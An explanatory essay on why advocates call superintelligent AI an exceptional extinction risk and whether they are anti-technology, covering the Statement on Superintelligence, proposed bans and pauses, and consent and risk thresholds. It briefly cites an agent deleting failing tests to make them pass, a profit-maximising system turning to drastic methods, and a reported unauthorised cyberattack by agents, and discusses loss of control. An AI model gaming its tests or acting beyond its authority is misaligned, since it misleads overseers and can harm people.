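# Why superintelligent AI is said to be an exceptional danger, and why people who would restrict it say they are not against technology

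## What is being claimed

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have both worked for years on the risks of advanced AI. They argue that an AI system far more capable than people would kill everyone on Earth if developers built it with anything like present methods, and that governments should stop all attempts to build one. The book's website, If Anyone Builds It, includes the question *Are you anti-technology?* They answer no, because "Superintelligent AI is a very unusual case." They say that they publicly champion other technologies, including nuclear energy, and that superintelligent AI differs in the scope of the risk. In their view, people may gamble with their own lives, but gambling with customers' lives is more serious, gambling with bystanders' lives is more serious still, and gambling with the whole human species is the most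 extreme case.

Other advocates of restriction also distinguish superintelligence from AI in general. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the American non-profit Future of Life Institute, told the news agency AFP that a person can favour more powerful AI tools for purposes such as curing cancer and still oppose superintelligence, according to Diario Extra's *Piden poner fin al desarrollo de la superinteligencia artificial*. In his September 2026 article *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti writes that the ban he wants "is not about AI in general", which he considers vital for defence, science and the economy.

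All of them argue that superintelligence warrants restriction for reasons that do not apply to technology in general, which can be called the exception claim. Some critics think this claim is a cover for hostility to progress, while others think it is sincere but mistaken about AI. Answering these two charges takes different evidence.

### The basic terms

Superintelligence means an AI system that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, including persuasion, hacking, scientific research and political strategy. A chess program that beats every living player does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. No existing system is generally recognized as superintelligent. Even Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, placed superintelligence in the future when he wrote in 2026 that it "is arriving", as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow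 as Meta Chief Warns 'Superintelligence Is Arriving'*.

Campaigners define superintelligence differently. The Future of Life Institute's own press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, has "most cognitive tasks" in place of "essentially all", which would include noticeably weaker systems. Miotti describes swarms of autonomous systems that no human can control. Defining superintelligence by ability alone leaves open the disputed question of whether people could control it. If a system counts as superintelligent only when nobody can control it, hardly anyone will defend building it, but that question is then settled by definition.

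An AI tool is a system built for a limited purpose and used under human direction. For example, a biologist enters a sequence of amino acids into a protein-structure predictor, the program returns a likely shape, and the biologist decides what to do with it. An agent chooses its own steps toward a goal over many actions. A coding agent repairing a fault will search through files, change code, run tests and try again, with nobody approving each step. The same language model can serve as a supervised assistant or run as an agent, so "tool" and "agent" describe how a system is used at least as much as the system itself.

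Misalignment is a system's pursuit of goals that its developers and users did not intend. If the coding agent gets its tests to pass by deleting the ones that fail, it meets the measure of success without doing what anyone wanted. The Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page gives a larger, hypothetical example in which a company tells an advanced system to maximise profits, and the system turns to drastic methods that nobody predicted. Misuse is a different danger, in which the system carries out the wishes of a user who wants to cause harm.

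An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a loss of humanity's prospects that nobody can undo. Everybody could live on in comfort and still suffer such a loss if machines held all the power and no human group could ever win it back. A war that killed a tenth of the world's people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, is the most widely signed version of the claim that superintelligent AI is an exceptional danger. Its signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

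The statement's short preamble contrasts AI tools with superintelligence. It says that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity, but that many leading companies also aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade. The concerns it lists range from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to extinction, so a person could sign without thinking extinction likely. That helps to explain why the signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry.

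Most of what AI companies sell is neither a protein predictor nor a superintelligence, and the Statement contains nothing about general-purpose models that fall between the two. The blogger Zvi, who signed the Statement, interprets it narrowly in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He takes it to prohibit any step with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence, while allowing ordinary AI work to continue.

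The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, whose text appears in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats both conditions from the earlier Statement but slightly weakens one. It requires consensus only that superintelligence *can* be done safely, while the Statement requires consensus that it *will* be. The Statement's wording is stricter because a company in a hurry could skip a safe method even if one existed.

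More than 700 people had signed the Statement at its launch, according to Diario Extra. The Future of Life Institute claimed over 15,000 signatures by that evening, and Zvi found 32,214 when he wrote about it. The highest and latest figure is 134,015, from the Future of Life Institute's list of open letters. The Statement's website has shown a lower total of 71,390.

The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that any worked-out version of such a policy "would not feel nice to sign", since it would need a global body with the power to stop everyone. Tegmark replied that people rightly called for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour is far easier to police, which seems correct, but this is an objection to the plan more than to the aim. A reader of Zvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met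 the two conditions. Probably none did, at least not in advance, but the signatories do not propose the conditions for fire or phones. The conditions are absurdly strict if superintelligence is much like earlier inventions, but the record of those inventions is irrelevant if it differs from them in the way the signatories believe. The Statement depends on the claim that superintelligence is an exception, but does nothing to prove it.

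### Ban, conditional ban, pause, slower pace

Miotti wants an outright worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. On 8 September 2026, Alex Sobel, a British member of parliament, introduced a bill to ban its development. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced their own bill to do so.

A conditional ban forbids development until stated conditions hold, as the Statement would. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a signatory, denies that this is "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and calls it a requirement for adequate safety measures (also quoted in Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*). On that reading it resembles drug licensing, where a maker must show that a product is safe before selling it. But a licensing authority lets companies develop the drug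 first, while the Statement forbids development. Ball had a similar concern. He wrote that he would have kept quiet about a text that said "we shouldn't do this ever", but he worried about waiting until someone proves safety because he could not see how existing research would proceed in the meantime. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised, because he had assumed that the drafters included the conditions as a concession to people like Ball.

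In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Its *FLI Open Letters* page records 31,810 signatures. According to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, the letter had no effect on the industry's pace. The proposed pause was much broader than the Statement, since it covered every leading model that laboratories were about to train, while the Statement covers a kind of system that nobody has yet built. Zvi declined to sign the letter but signed the Statement. He argues that sceptics have little reason to mind the Statement, since on their own view superintelligence is many years away and a prohibition would stop almost nothing in the meantime. This argument becomes less reassuring as superintelligence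 gets nearer.

A slower pace means that development continues, but later or in smaller steps. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools that such a slowdown would need, Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Team Human is collecting signatures for a "global slowdown through international agreements" in *Keep Humans in Control of AI*. OpenAI has proposed a policy between a slower pace and a conditional ban. It would set adjustable limits on how capable models may become relative to people, and developers would demonstrate their safeguards before crossing each threshold. The company added that it would rather never build superintelligence than build one that took control of the future away from humanity, according to Nex Panama's *OpenAI propone límites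 globales a la superinteligencia para garantizar el control humano*.

These camps disagree. Miotti thinks that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat", because a machine that nobody can control is as deadly in 2035 as in 2030. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, whom Common Dreams quotes, wants both a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

### A claim about people and a claim about the world

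The exception claim combines two statements. The first is that people who call for restricting superintelligence support other technologies, which can be checked against their books, campaigns and public positions. The second is that superintelligence differs from other inventions in ways that justify different treatment, but their records can't establish whether that is true.

People who want to restrict superintelligent AI may support other technologies, such as nuclear power and rockets, and still be wrong that AI is exceptionally dangerous. Yann LeCun, a founder of modern machine learning, would say they are wrong. The News' *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* reports that LeCun attributes recent security incidents to engineering failures and sees no existential risk in them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold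 that AI is a "normal technology" that may transform society as electricity did while people stay in charge of it.

Someone who would have opposed the railway and the telephone can still be right about superintelligence, just as someone who predicts rain every morning is right on the days it rains.

The claim that people who would restrict superintelligent AI are not against technology also has to be judged person by person, because their attitudes to technology differ. The Pro-Human AI Declaration warns against "an influential fringe" that favours altering humanity or replacing it, while Yudkowsky and Soares advocate augmenting human intelligence.

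Whether people who would restrict superintelligent AI oppose technology in general matters mostly because outsiders cannot check the technical arguments for themselves and have to decide whose alarm to take seriously. They learn little from a warning by someone who objects to every new machine, but a warning from someone who has welcomed nearly all of them suggests that something about AI in particular prompted it. This is modest evidence that the advocates are reacting to AI itself, and hardly any evidence that they have understood it.

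### "Technology" as a category

Holly Elmore's *The "technology" bucket error* (2023) attacks the assumption behind the question "are you for or against technology?" A bucket error, a term Elmore takes from Anna Salamon, is the mistake of treating several separate ideas as one. In Salamon's example, a small girl believes that writers spell correctly. When someone points out a misspelled word, she denies it in tears, because she thinks admitting the mistake would mean she cannot be a writer.

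Elmore thinks adults do this with "technology". The word covers ploughs, hair clips, computer viruses and glucose monitors. These all apply knowledge and tend to increase what people can do, but such an abstract similarity predicts almost nothing about whether a new technology will do good. People who cite technology's good record also tend to leave out chemical and nuclear weapons, which are technologies too.

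Elmore disputes the choice of reference class, which is the set of past cases a forecaster compares with a new case to estimate how it will go. This choice can decide the forecast. The record looks good if AI is classed among "technologies", but much worse if it is classed among "weapons" or "alien minds", as Elmore suggests it equally might be. She would rather use narrow classes for narrow questions, such as other machine-learning models for predicting what AI will be able to do, and otherwise reason directly about what a more intelligent entity could do to people. She answers the objection that the world has never ended before by noting that most species have died out, and that if humanity had too, nobody would be left to count the case. Her answer shows that humanity's survival so far is weak evidence of safety, but not that the danger is high.

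If this argument is right, there is no general rule about technology, so superintelligence cannot be an exception to one, and "I support technology, but not this" means no more than "this is dangerous". In a reply under the essay, Matthew Barnett agrees that nobody can treat "technology is good" as a premise, but he thinks it is a fair rule of thumb, like "lying is bad", which strong enough evidence can override. He also suspects that most people are inclined to pessimism about anything new, including AI. On his account, those who claim an exception bear the burden of proof, and the dispute is over whether they have met it.

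Barnett and Julian Hazell, another commenter, then disagree over what would make AI an exception. Barnett thinks AI will most probably turn out well, perhaps better than any earlier technology, so he does not consider it an exception, although he thinks the existential risk is far too high and wants careful regulation. Hazell describes a person who sees a 90 per cent chance of a wonderful outcome and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, but still treats AI as an exception to the rule because the stakes are so large and reversing course would be so hard. The two would support many of the same policies. Hazell's sense is enough for the exception claim, because its defenders need to show only an unacceptable chance of something irreversible, even if disaster is not the most likely result.

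The evidence on whether advocates of restriction are against technology is what they have said and done about other technologies. The evidence on the danger of superintelligent AI and the case for restricting it comes from arguments about consent, testing and machines with goals; earlier alarms and bans; experiments and incidents with AI systems; forecasts and surveys; and the texts and likely costs of the proposed laws.

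## What advocates of restriction say about other technologies

Yudkowsky and Soares want the strictest halt on superintelligence, but they are unusually permissive about other inventions. Besides nuclear energy, they champion cryonics, human intelligence augmentation and human challenge trials on the If Anyone Builds It website. Cryonics is the freezing of people at death in the hope that future medicine will revive them. Human intelligence augmentation means making people smarter by technical means, such as changes to the brain or genes. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine or drug works.

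They would also let customers risk their own lives on "a mad invention", as long as the customers understand the dangers. They even applaud some technologies that hurt people who never agreed to the risk. London's coal smoke caused a lot of lung cancer, they write, but the city burned the coal to industrialise, and industrialisation left the world better off. They accept some deaths among bystanders for the sake of progress, and object only to gambling with everyone's lives.

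They say some of these views are unpopular with the readers they expect. That makes the list more believable than praise for solar panels would be, since supporting cryonics wins few allies. But the list is still a self-description, and Yudkowsky's actions before anyone asked whether he was against technology are better evidence.

In 2000, at about the age of twenty, Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to build a superintelligence as soon as possible. He assumed that a mind far more intelligent than ours would see what was right and do it, so each year of delay meant more deaths. Over the next few years he came to think instead that intelligence is skill at reaching goals, and that more of it does not make those goals kind. The institute began working on how to make such a machine safe and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which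 Soares went on to lead.

So Yudkowsky changed his mind about one fact concerning machines and stayed enthusiastic about the rest of technology, as one would expect from the exception claim. A critic could argue from the same history that his confidence now is a poor guide, because he was also confident about superintelligence at twenty and, by his own later account, badly wrong.

### Optimists who want to choose the direction

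Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published the 10,000-word essay "My techno-optimism" in November 2023. Fortune (2023) described it as a response to a similarly titled manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin explained its argument in 2024 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. He had drawn three versions of a traveller on a road. In the accelerationist version, a bear is chasing the traveller towards a bright castle, and anyone who slows down dies. In the pessimist's version, the bright castle is behind the traveller and a dark one is ahead. Buterin's own version has the bear and a fork in the road, so the traveller has to keep moving and choose a path.

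He takes the benefits of technology seriously. His chart of life expectancy shows the world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward, but the rise over the century outweighs them all. He says Germany was a significantly better place to live in 1955 than in 1930. But he also argues that AI is "fundamentally different from other tech", and his first reason concerns the question Elmore raised about what to compare it with. AI may be like the printing press, which angered people and turned out well, or like the much rarer cases in which a more intelligent or more powerful species displaced a weaker one. He grants that AI has so far been a tool, but expects it to become more than that if the trend continues. In 2024 he put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 8 or 9 per cent, down from about 10, because progress over the previous year had seemed slower than people expected.

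Buterin proposes "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, rather than a ban. It means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves. He fears a totalitarian world government as well as a rogue machine, and thinks that giving one organisation all power over AI would create a Big Brother nobody could escape. In January 2025 he added an emergency measure in case legal liability rules proved too weak. Bitcoinist reported that the most powerful AI hardware would need new signatures every week from several international bodies, which would let humanity cut the world's computing capacity by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. This pause would be temporary, but far more drastic than most governments have considered. It is also hard to reconcile with his fear of central authority, even with the signatures divided among several bodies.

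Buterin's later statements are consistent with this position. In February 2026 he wrote that he wanted "a positive direction rather than embracing undifferentiated acceleration", according to Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026). By December he was criticising a strategy called Plan C, in which safety-minded laboratories get ahead of less trusted rivals, push for a worldwide halt and share out the gains afterwards. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) summarises his objection that, if several laboratories adopt the plan, each will treat the others' progress as a threat, and the plan will become the race it was supposed to end. He would rather spread defensive tools widely, and he has some sympathy for developers who publish their models' weights, the numbers needed to run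 a model. Most people who want a ban would find publishing weights alarming, because nobody can withdraw a model once it is published.

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, worked on AI from 2011 to 2015 and wrote a book on neural networks. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) says he considered a career as an anti-AI activist and taking his book offline. He decided that such steps were reflexive, and tried to work out where the danger lay.

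Nielsen traces the danger to science and technology as a whole. As people understand the world better, individuals and small groups gain more power both to improve it and to wreck it. His worst case is a "recipe for ruin", a simple, inexpensive set of instructions that a few people of ordinary education and means could use to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today, but Nielsen expects someone to find one eventually if discovery continues under present institutions. Superintelligence makes the problem more urgent because it could lead to that discovery sooner, and because it might itself take over. Nielsen says that if superintelligence were not on the horizon, he would probably leave the problem to later generations.

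Nielsen, then, thinks superintelligence differs from other dangerous inventions mostly in degree. He also does not think obedience would make a machine safe, since a very powerful system could do enormous harm in the service of a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that tried to obtain weapons of mass destruction. Intelligence augmentation, which Yudkowsky and Soares champion, might help against a rogue machine, but he warns that it could also create new opportunities for misuse. If there is no defence against some recipe for ruin, he thinks the only protection is likely to be suppressing the branches of research that lead to it. People who suspect that an exception for AI would spread to other fields can fairly cite that passage.

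### Warnings from inside the companies

Jack Clark, a former technology journalist, co-founded Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech to a conference in Berkeley, Clark (2025) calls himself a "true technology optimist" and also "deeply afraid". He uses "optimist" in an unusual sense, to mean someone who thinks that people can build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as a person at nearly all intellectual work), perhaps soon. A pessimist, on his definition, thinks AGI is impossible. Optimism in this sense is a forecast about what people can build, so someone who expected AGI to kill everybody could share it.

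Clark adds that he is optimistic about getting such systems to work for people, although "success isn't certain". He is afraid because developers grow these systems more than they design them, and because the systems have begun to contribute to their successors. He wants companies to listen to labour groups and religious leaders. He also wants the public to force companies to publish what they know about jobs, mental health and misaligned systems, but he does not call for a ban or a pause.

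In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He has personal reasons to want this. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. In the same essay, he asks the industry to make models more capable at a slower rate. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he was persuaded by AI's growing ability to develop more advanced AI and by an unauthorised cyberattack by OpenAI's agents. His plan starts with independent evaluators working inside each leading company. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits, and their governments would seek cooperation with authoritarian states where possible.

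Amodei wants AI development to slow down but does not want a ban. He says "Progress will still seem fast", and he thinks that abstaining would deprive humanity of the benefits or hand the technology to authoritarian powers. He does not quite claim that AI is an exception among technologies. He hopes it will be the latest "in a long line of technological miracles", though with serious risks because it is so powerful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the odds of disaster depend on how people build AI and how societies govern it, and rejects the picture of AI as a roll of dice with fixed odds. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that nobody yet knows a good way to build it, so building it carefully does not help much.

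Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. Its researchers do not think anyone can prevent superintelligence for good, but they want to give the world time to prepare.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning. Mint reports that, days before Amodei's first essay, Anthropic researchers were saying AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a post by Alberto on the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, credits Coxon's resignation with bringing concern about safety into the mainstream. EconoTimes reported that Buterin has since recommended much the same course, under the name "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", to workers who think their own projects are too dangerous.

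Alexandr Wang kept his job as head of Meta's Superintelligence Labs. NDTV's *Meta AI Chief Alexandr Wang Warns Of 'Superintelligence'* (2026) dates his post on the arrival of superintelligence to 22 November 2026. In the post, he finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems improves the next. He also objects to a "handover" of society to AI and calls it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable.

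Wang warns about superintelligence, but it is a stretch to list him among those who would restrict it. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, noticed that Wang never proposes that Meta slow down or stop, or that a government should make it. In a follow-up in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, Wang pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model for months. He added that Mark Zuckerberg had asked all laboratories to devote the vast majority of their computing power to serving people and customers rather than to recursive self-improvement. Development would probably slow if laboratories did that, but it is only a request, and each company could still decide how much computing power to keep for self-improvement.

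### A coalition that agrees on one thing

None of these technologists speaks for the whole movement. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a pause on advanced AI and a national moratorium on data centres, in addition to a ban on superintelligence, Common Dreams reports. The moratorium would affect much more than superintelligence, because hospitals' diagnostic programs and biologists' protein predictors also need computers. Sanders attacks transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to exceed present human limits, but he grants that AI has value in science and health. In his 2026 encyclical, Pope Leo XIV raises objections based on human dignity, which would apply even to a superintelligence that its makers could control perfectly.

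Others fall in between. Fithian would stop training new frontier models at once and negotiate a deal with China, so that society can get used to "the revolutionary tech we already have", a phrase that suggests no hostility to technology in general. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety non-profit called Neolithic, wants a temporary global pause. His reasons include AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioterrorism, as well as loss of control.

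*Keep the Coalition Large*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, advises against extending the campaign to ban superintelligence to AI as such. Some supporters would like to do this, and suggest taking a stand against AI art or robotic weapons to simplify the message. The page argues that the coalition should have room for people who disagree about drone warfare, self-driving cars and AI in schools, and that it will break up if joining means accepting a long list of other positions. It compares this with the Cold War, when East and West each thought the other a terrible threat but treated nuclear annihilation as a threat of a different kind, and so managed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and agree on treaties.

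This is sensible politics, but a coalition that never asks its members what they think of other technologies can't cite its membership as proof that they like those technologies. Some members do and some don't, and an outsider can't tell which from a signature on a petition.

Distrust of the technology industry also doesn't reliably lead people to fear superintelligence. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, also in Common Dreams, says that the danger comes from "technofascists" and that there is no risk of superintelligence arriving. If alarm about superintelligence were just dislike of technology companies, we would expect her to share it.

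### The charge of Luddism

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, and their name is now used for anyone who resists new technology. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, makes the most sweeping version of the charge that people who would restrict AI are against technology. He claims that slowing AI will lead to deaths, and he calls deaths that AI would have prevented a form of murder. He lists "existential risk" alongside "sustainability" and "de-growth" as names for a long campaign against technology.

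This is wrong as a description of Yudkowsky or Buterin. De-growth campaigners do not usually defend London's coal smoke. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, said that Andreessen had shared Buterin's essay approvingly, and so had an account devoted to warning that AI may kill everyone. Wiblin thought it might be the only thing both had ever endorsed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement on Superintelligence as "Zvi", is not hostile to machines either, and regularly reviews new models. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that he does most of his work with Claude Opus 5.5, and also that it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build a superintelligence without a good plan for what follows.

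The charge of being against technology can also concern the effects of restriction, and good intentions do not answer that version. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause would probably become permanent, whatever its supporters want. On this account, AI advances through Moore's law, the long and steady improvement of computer chips, and through investment, which has grown enormously but depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. A pause would break that momentum and drive investors away, leaving only the slower improvement in chips. wolajacy thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than running a moderate existential risk.

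Listing the technologies a person likes does not rebut this argument, since someone can love technology and still vote for a law that stops it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the risk is far greater than moderate. Buterin and Amodei put more weight on the benefits, so they have more reason to worry that a pause might never end.

### The charge of transhumanism

Other critics make the opposite accusation, that the advocates are far too fond of technology. Émile Torres, a philosopher, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, coined the word TESCREAL for a family of overlapping movements that includes transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that people in these movements dream of a future in which enhanced or digital beings take over from ordinary humans, and that this dream set off the race to build AGI. Torres places both those who warn of doom and those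 who want to accelerate AI development in this family, and says they disagree about how likely doom is.

The advocates' history gives a good deal of support to their claim that they are not against technology. Yudkowsky founded an institute to build superintelligence. Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the danger widely known, had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, partly by helping the laboratory DeepMind find funding. Altman may have been teasing, but people who spent years telling clever young engineers that superintelligence would be the most important invention in history should have expected some of them to try to build it.

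Yudkowsky and Soares do not deny the part of the charge that concerns their values, and they openly advocate intelligence augmentation. *Keep the Coalition Large* asks whether humanity should "go extinct, and be replaced by something bleak", and a suspicious reader will wonder whether replacement by something splendid would be acceptable. Mowshowitz is clearer. He opposes "handoverism", the view that people should give the future over to AI, even for a superintelligence that does what its makers intended. Advocates of restriction therefore have no single view of what should come after present-day humans, and Torres's description fits some of them much better than others.

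Even where it applies, it is a poor argument against restriction. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks rather than attempt AGI, which is close to what Tegmark and Miotti ask for. They distrust the people who would restrict superintelligence, but they would be glad if nobody built it.

### What a record is worth

Records like these are mainly evidence of sincerity, and that evidence is strongest when the speaker had something to lose by being honest. Coxon gave up his job. Yudkowsky and Soares volunteered opinions that they expected their readers to dislike. Sincerity is harder to judge for Amodei and Wang, because each speaks for a company that competes to build the systems he warns about. Alberto mentions two readings of Amodei's essay, one that it is a marketing ploy ahead of a share sale and another that pacing is nowhere near enough.

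An advocate's enthusiasm for technology is also weaker evidence about AI than it looks, because the enthusiasm and the fear may have the same source. Someone who believes that technology can do almost anything will expect great things from it and will also easily believe that it could end the world. Nielsen makes a similar observation, that the people who worry about extinction tend to be those who feel instinctively that recipes for ruin exist and can be found. He suspects that training shapes this instinct, and that many economists are unmoved because they have less sense than physicists or chemists of how much potential lies hidden in matter.

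Nielsen does not think outsiders should defer to anybody's instinct. When Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt to the atomic bomb, they brought detailed claims about which materials would undergo fission and how the reaction would run away. Nielsen accepts that it is reasonable to demand the same detail about superintelligence. He admits that this is hard to provide, because if a person can describe a route to catastrophe in detail, finding it did not take superhuman intelligence.

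## Risks to everyone, consent, and how much danger is acceptable

Yudkowsky and Soares argue on If Anyone Builds It that AI should be treated differently because of what they call "scope", and they base this on a ranking of four gambles by who might die. An inventor who jumps off a tower in a home-made wingsuit risks only his own life. A company that sells seats in an experimental submarine risks the lives of its customers, who can read the warnings and stay ashore. The owner of a smelter endangers the neighbours, who never agreed to breathe its fumes, but people in the next town are safe. A company that builds a superintelligence it cannot control endangers everyone.

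The argument has three premises: the people at risk have not consented, everyone is at risk, and the odds are poor. The lack of consent matters less to the argument than it first seems to. Yudkowsky and Soares excuse London's coal smoke because of the wealth that followed, even though nobody had agreed to breathe it, so they cannot think it is always wrong to risk people's lives without asking. But that excuse applies only if some people survive. A disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to enjoy the gains, compensate the victims or learn from the mistake.

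The odds matter just as much, although the website introduces them with "doubly so", as if they only reinforced a case already made. Every action has some minute chance of ending the world. A driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war, and nobody concludes that driving should be forbidden. A risk to everyone is therefore not enough to rule something out. It lowers the odds of disaster that people should accept, and the action should be ruled out only if its actual odds are above that limit.

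Because superintelligence could endanger everyone, someone who thinks "awful" is an exaggeration and puts the risk at one in twenty can still accept the argument for treating it as an exception. But an engineered plague might also endanger everyone, so the scope of the danger puts superintelligence in a small class but does not make it unique.

### Who would have to agree

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström imagines a family in a taxi. A bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares this with Sam Altman's decision to release a new model, but admits that the cases differ, because a useful model does far more good than saving five minutes and nobody knows the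 probability of catastrophe. Unlike the driver, however, Altman did not ask the people he was putting at risk.

Informed consent is hard to apply to eight billion people. In medicine, it means that a patient who understands the dangers can refuse. If everyone had that right over large projects, one person could stop any of them, and technological progress would end. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects to calling an arrangement informed consent if it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström accepts that the medical idea fits badly and asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know something about it. In a later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, he suggests that companies should need the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

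No such vote has taken place, and no institution exists that could hold one. A majority also can't consent on behalf of the minority, who would die as well. Still, collective consent suits a danger that nobody can opt out of, and it is more reasonable to demand than a veto for every person. It would settle who decides, but the voters would still need to know how much danger is too much.

### What regulators accept

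Regulators already put numbers on dangers that people did not choose. Aviation authorities in America and Europe want any failure that would destroy a large airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they take to mean a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. The American nuclear regulator aims to keep the chance of core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and begins to break down, to about one in ten thousand per reactor-year. The nuclear figure is looser partly because the containment building often confines the effects of core damage. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 melted much of a reactor's core without killing anyone at the time.

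Neither standard was written for risks that could end the world, and the nearest precedent for judging such a risk is a story about the first atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested to a few colleagues at Berkeley that the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released might then fuse more nitrogen, until the whole atmosphere burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior, Arthur Compton, about the concern.

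The novelist Pearl Buck published Compton's account in 1959. According to the passage in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the work continued.

There are good reasons to doubt this figure. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos and made the first check of Teller's idea, called the worry "absolute nonsense" in a 1991 interview in Horgan, *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. He said he had quickly found the reaction incredibly unlikely, that the physicist Emil Konopinski had later shown in detail why it was impossible, and that Compton had seen neither calculation. When the story resurfaced in 1975, Bethe wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood"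 Compton and that there had been "no chance whatever" of igniting the air. The number also differs between accounts. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

The written record is less conclusive than Bethe's memory. Häggström quotes the last sentence of the 1946 report by Konopinski and his colleagues, which calls further work on the subject "highly desirable". The famous threshold comes from a novelist's account of what one administrator remembered seventeen years later, and the best-informed physicist thought the danger was zero.

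Compton described a rule under which he would have let an enemy win the race rather than accept a chance of ending humanity. Buck quoted him as preferring "the slavery of the Nazis" to that chance. According to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, Max Tegmark told reporters that AI companies should adopt the same practice by calculating a "Compton constant", the probability of losing control of a superintelligence.

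Bethe could use known physics to work out whether two nitrogen nuclei would react, but nobody has an equivalent theory of superintelligence. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Compton's rule doesn't help someone who can't calculate the risk, unless people also agree on what to do in the meantime. Häggström thinks that developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a system.

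### Comparing the numbers

Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction. Compton's reported limit was three in a million, so the risk would be about 33,000 times what he said he would accept. On Horgan's version of the figure, it would be 300,000 times.

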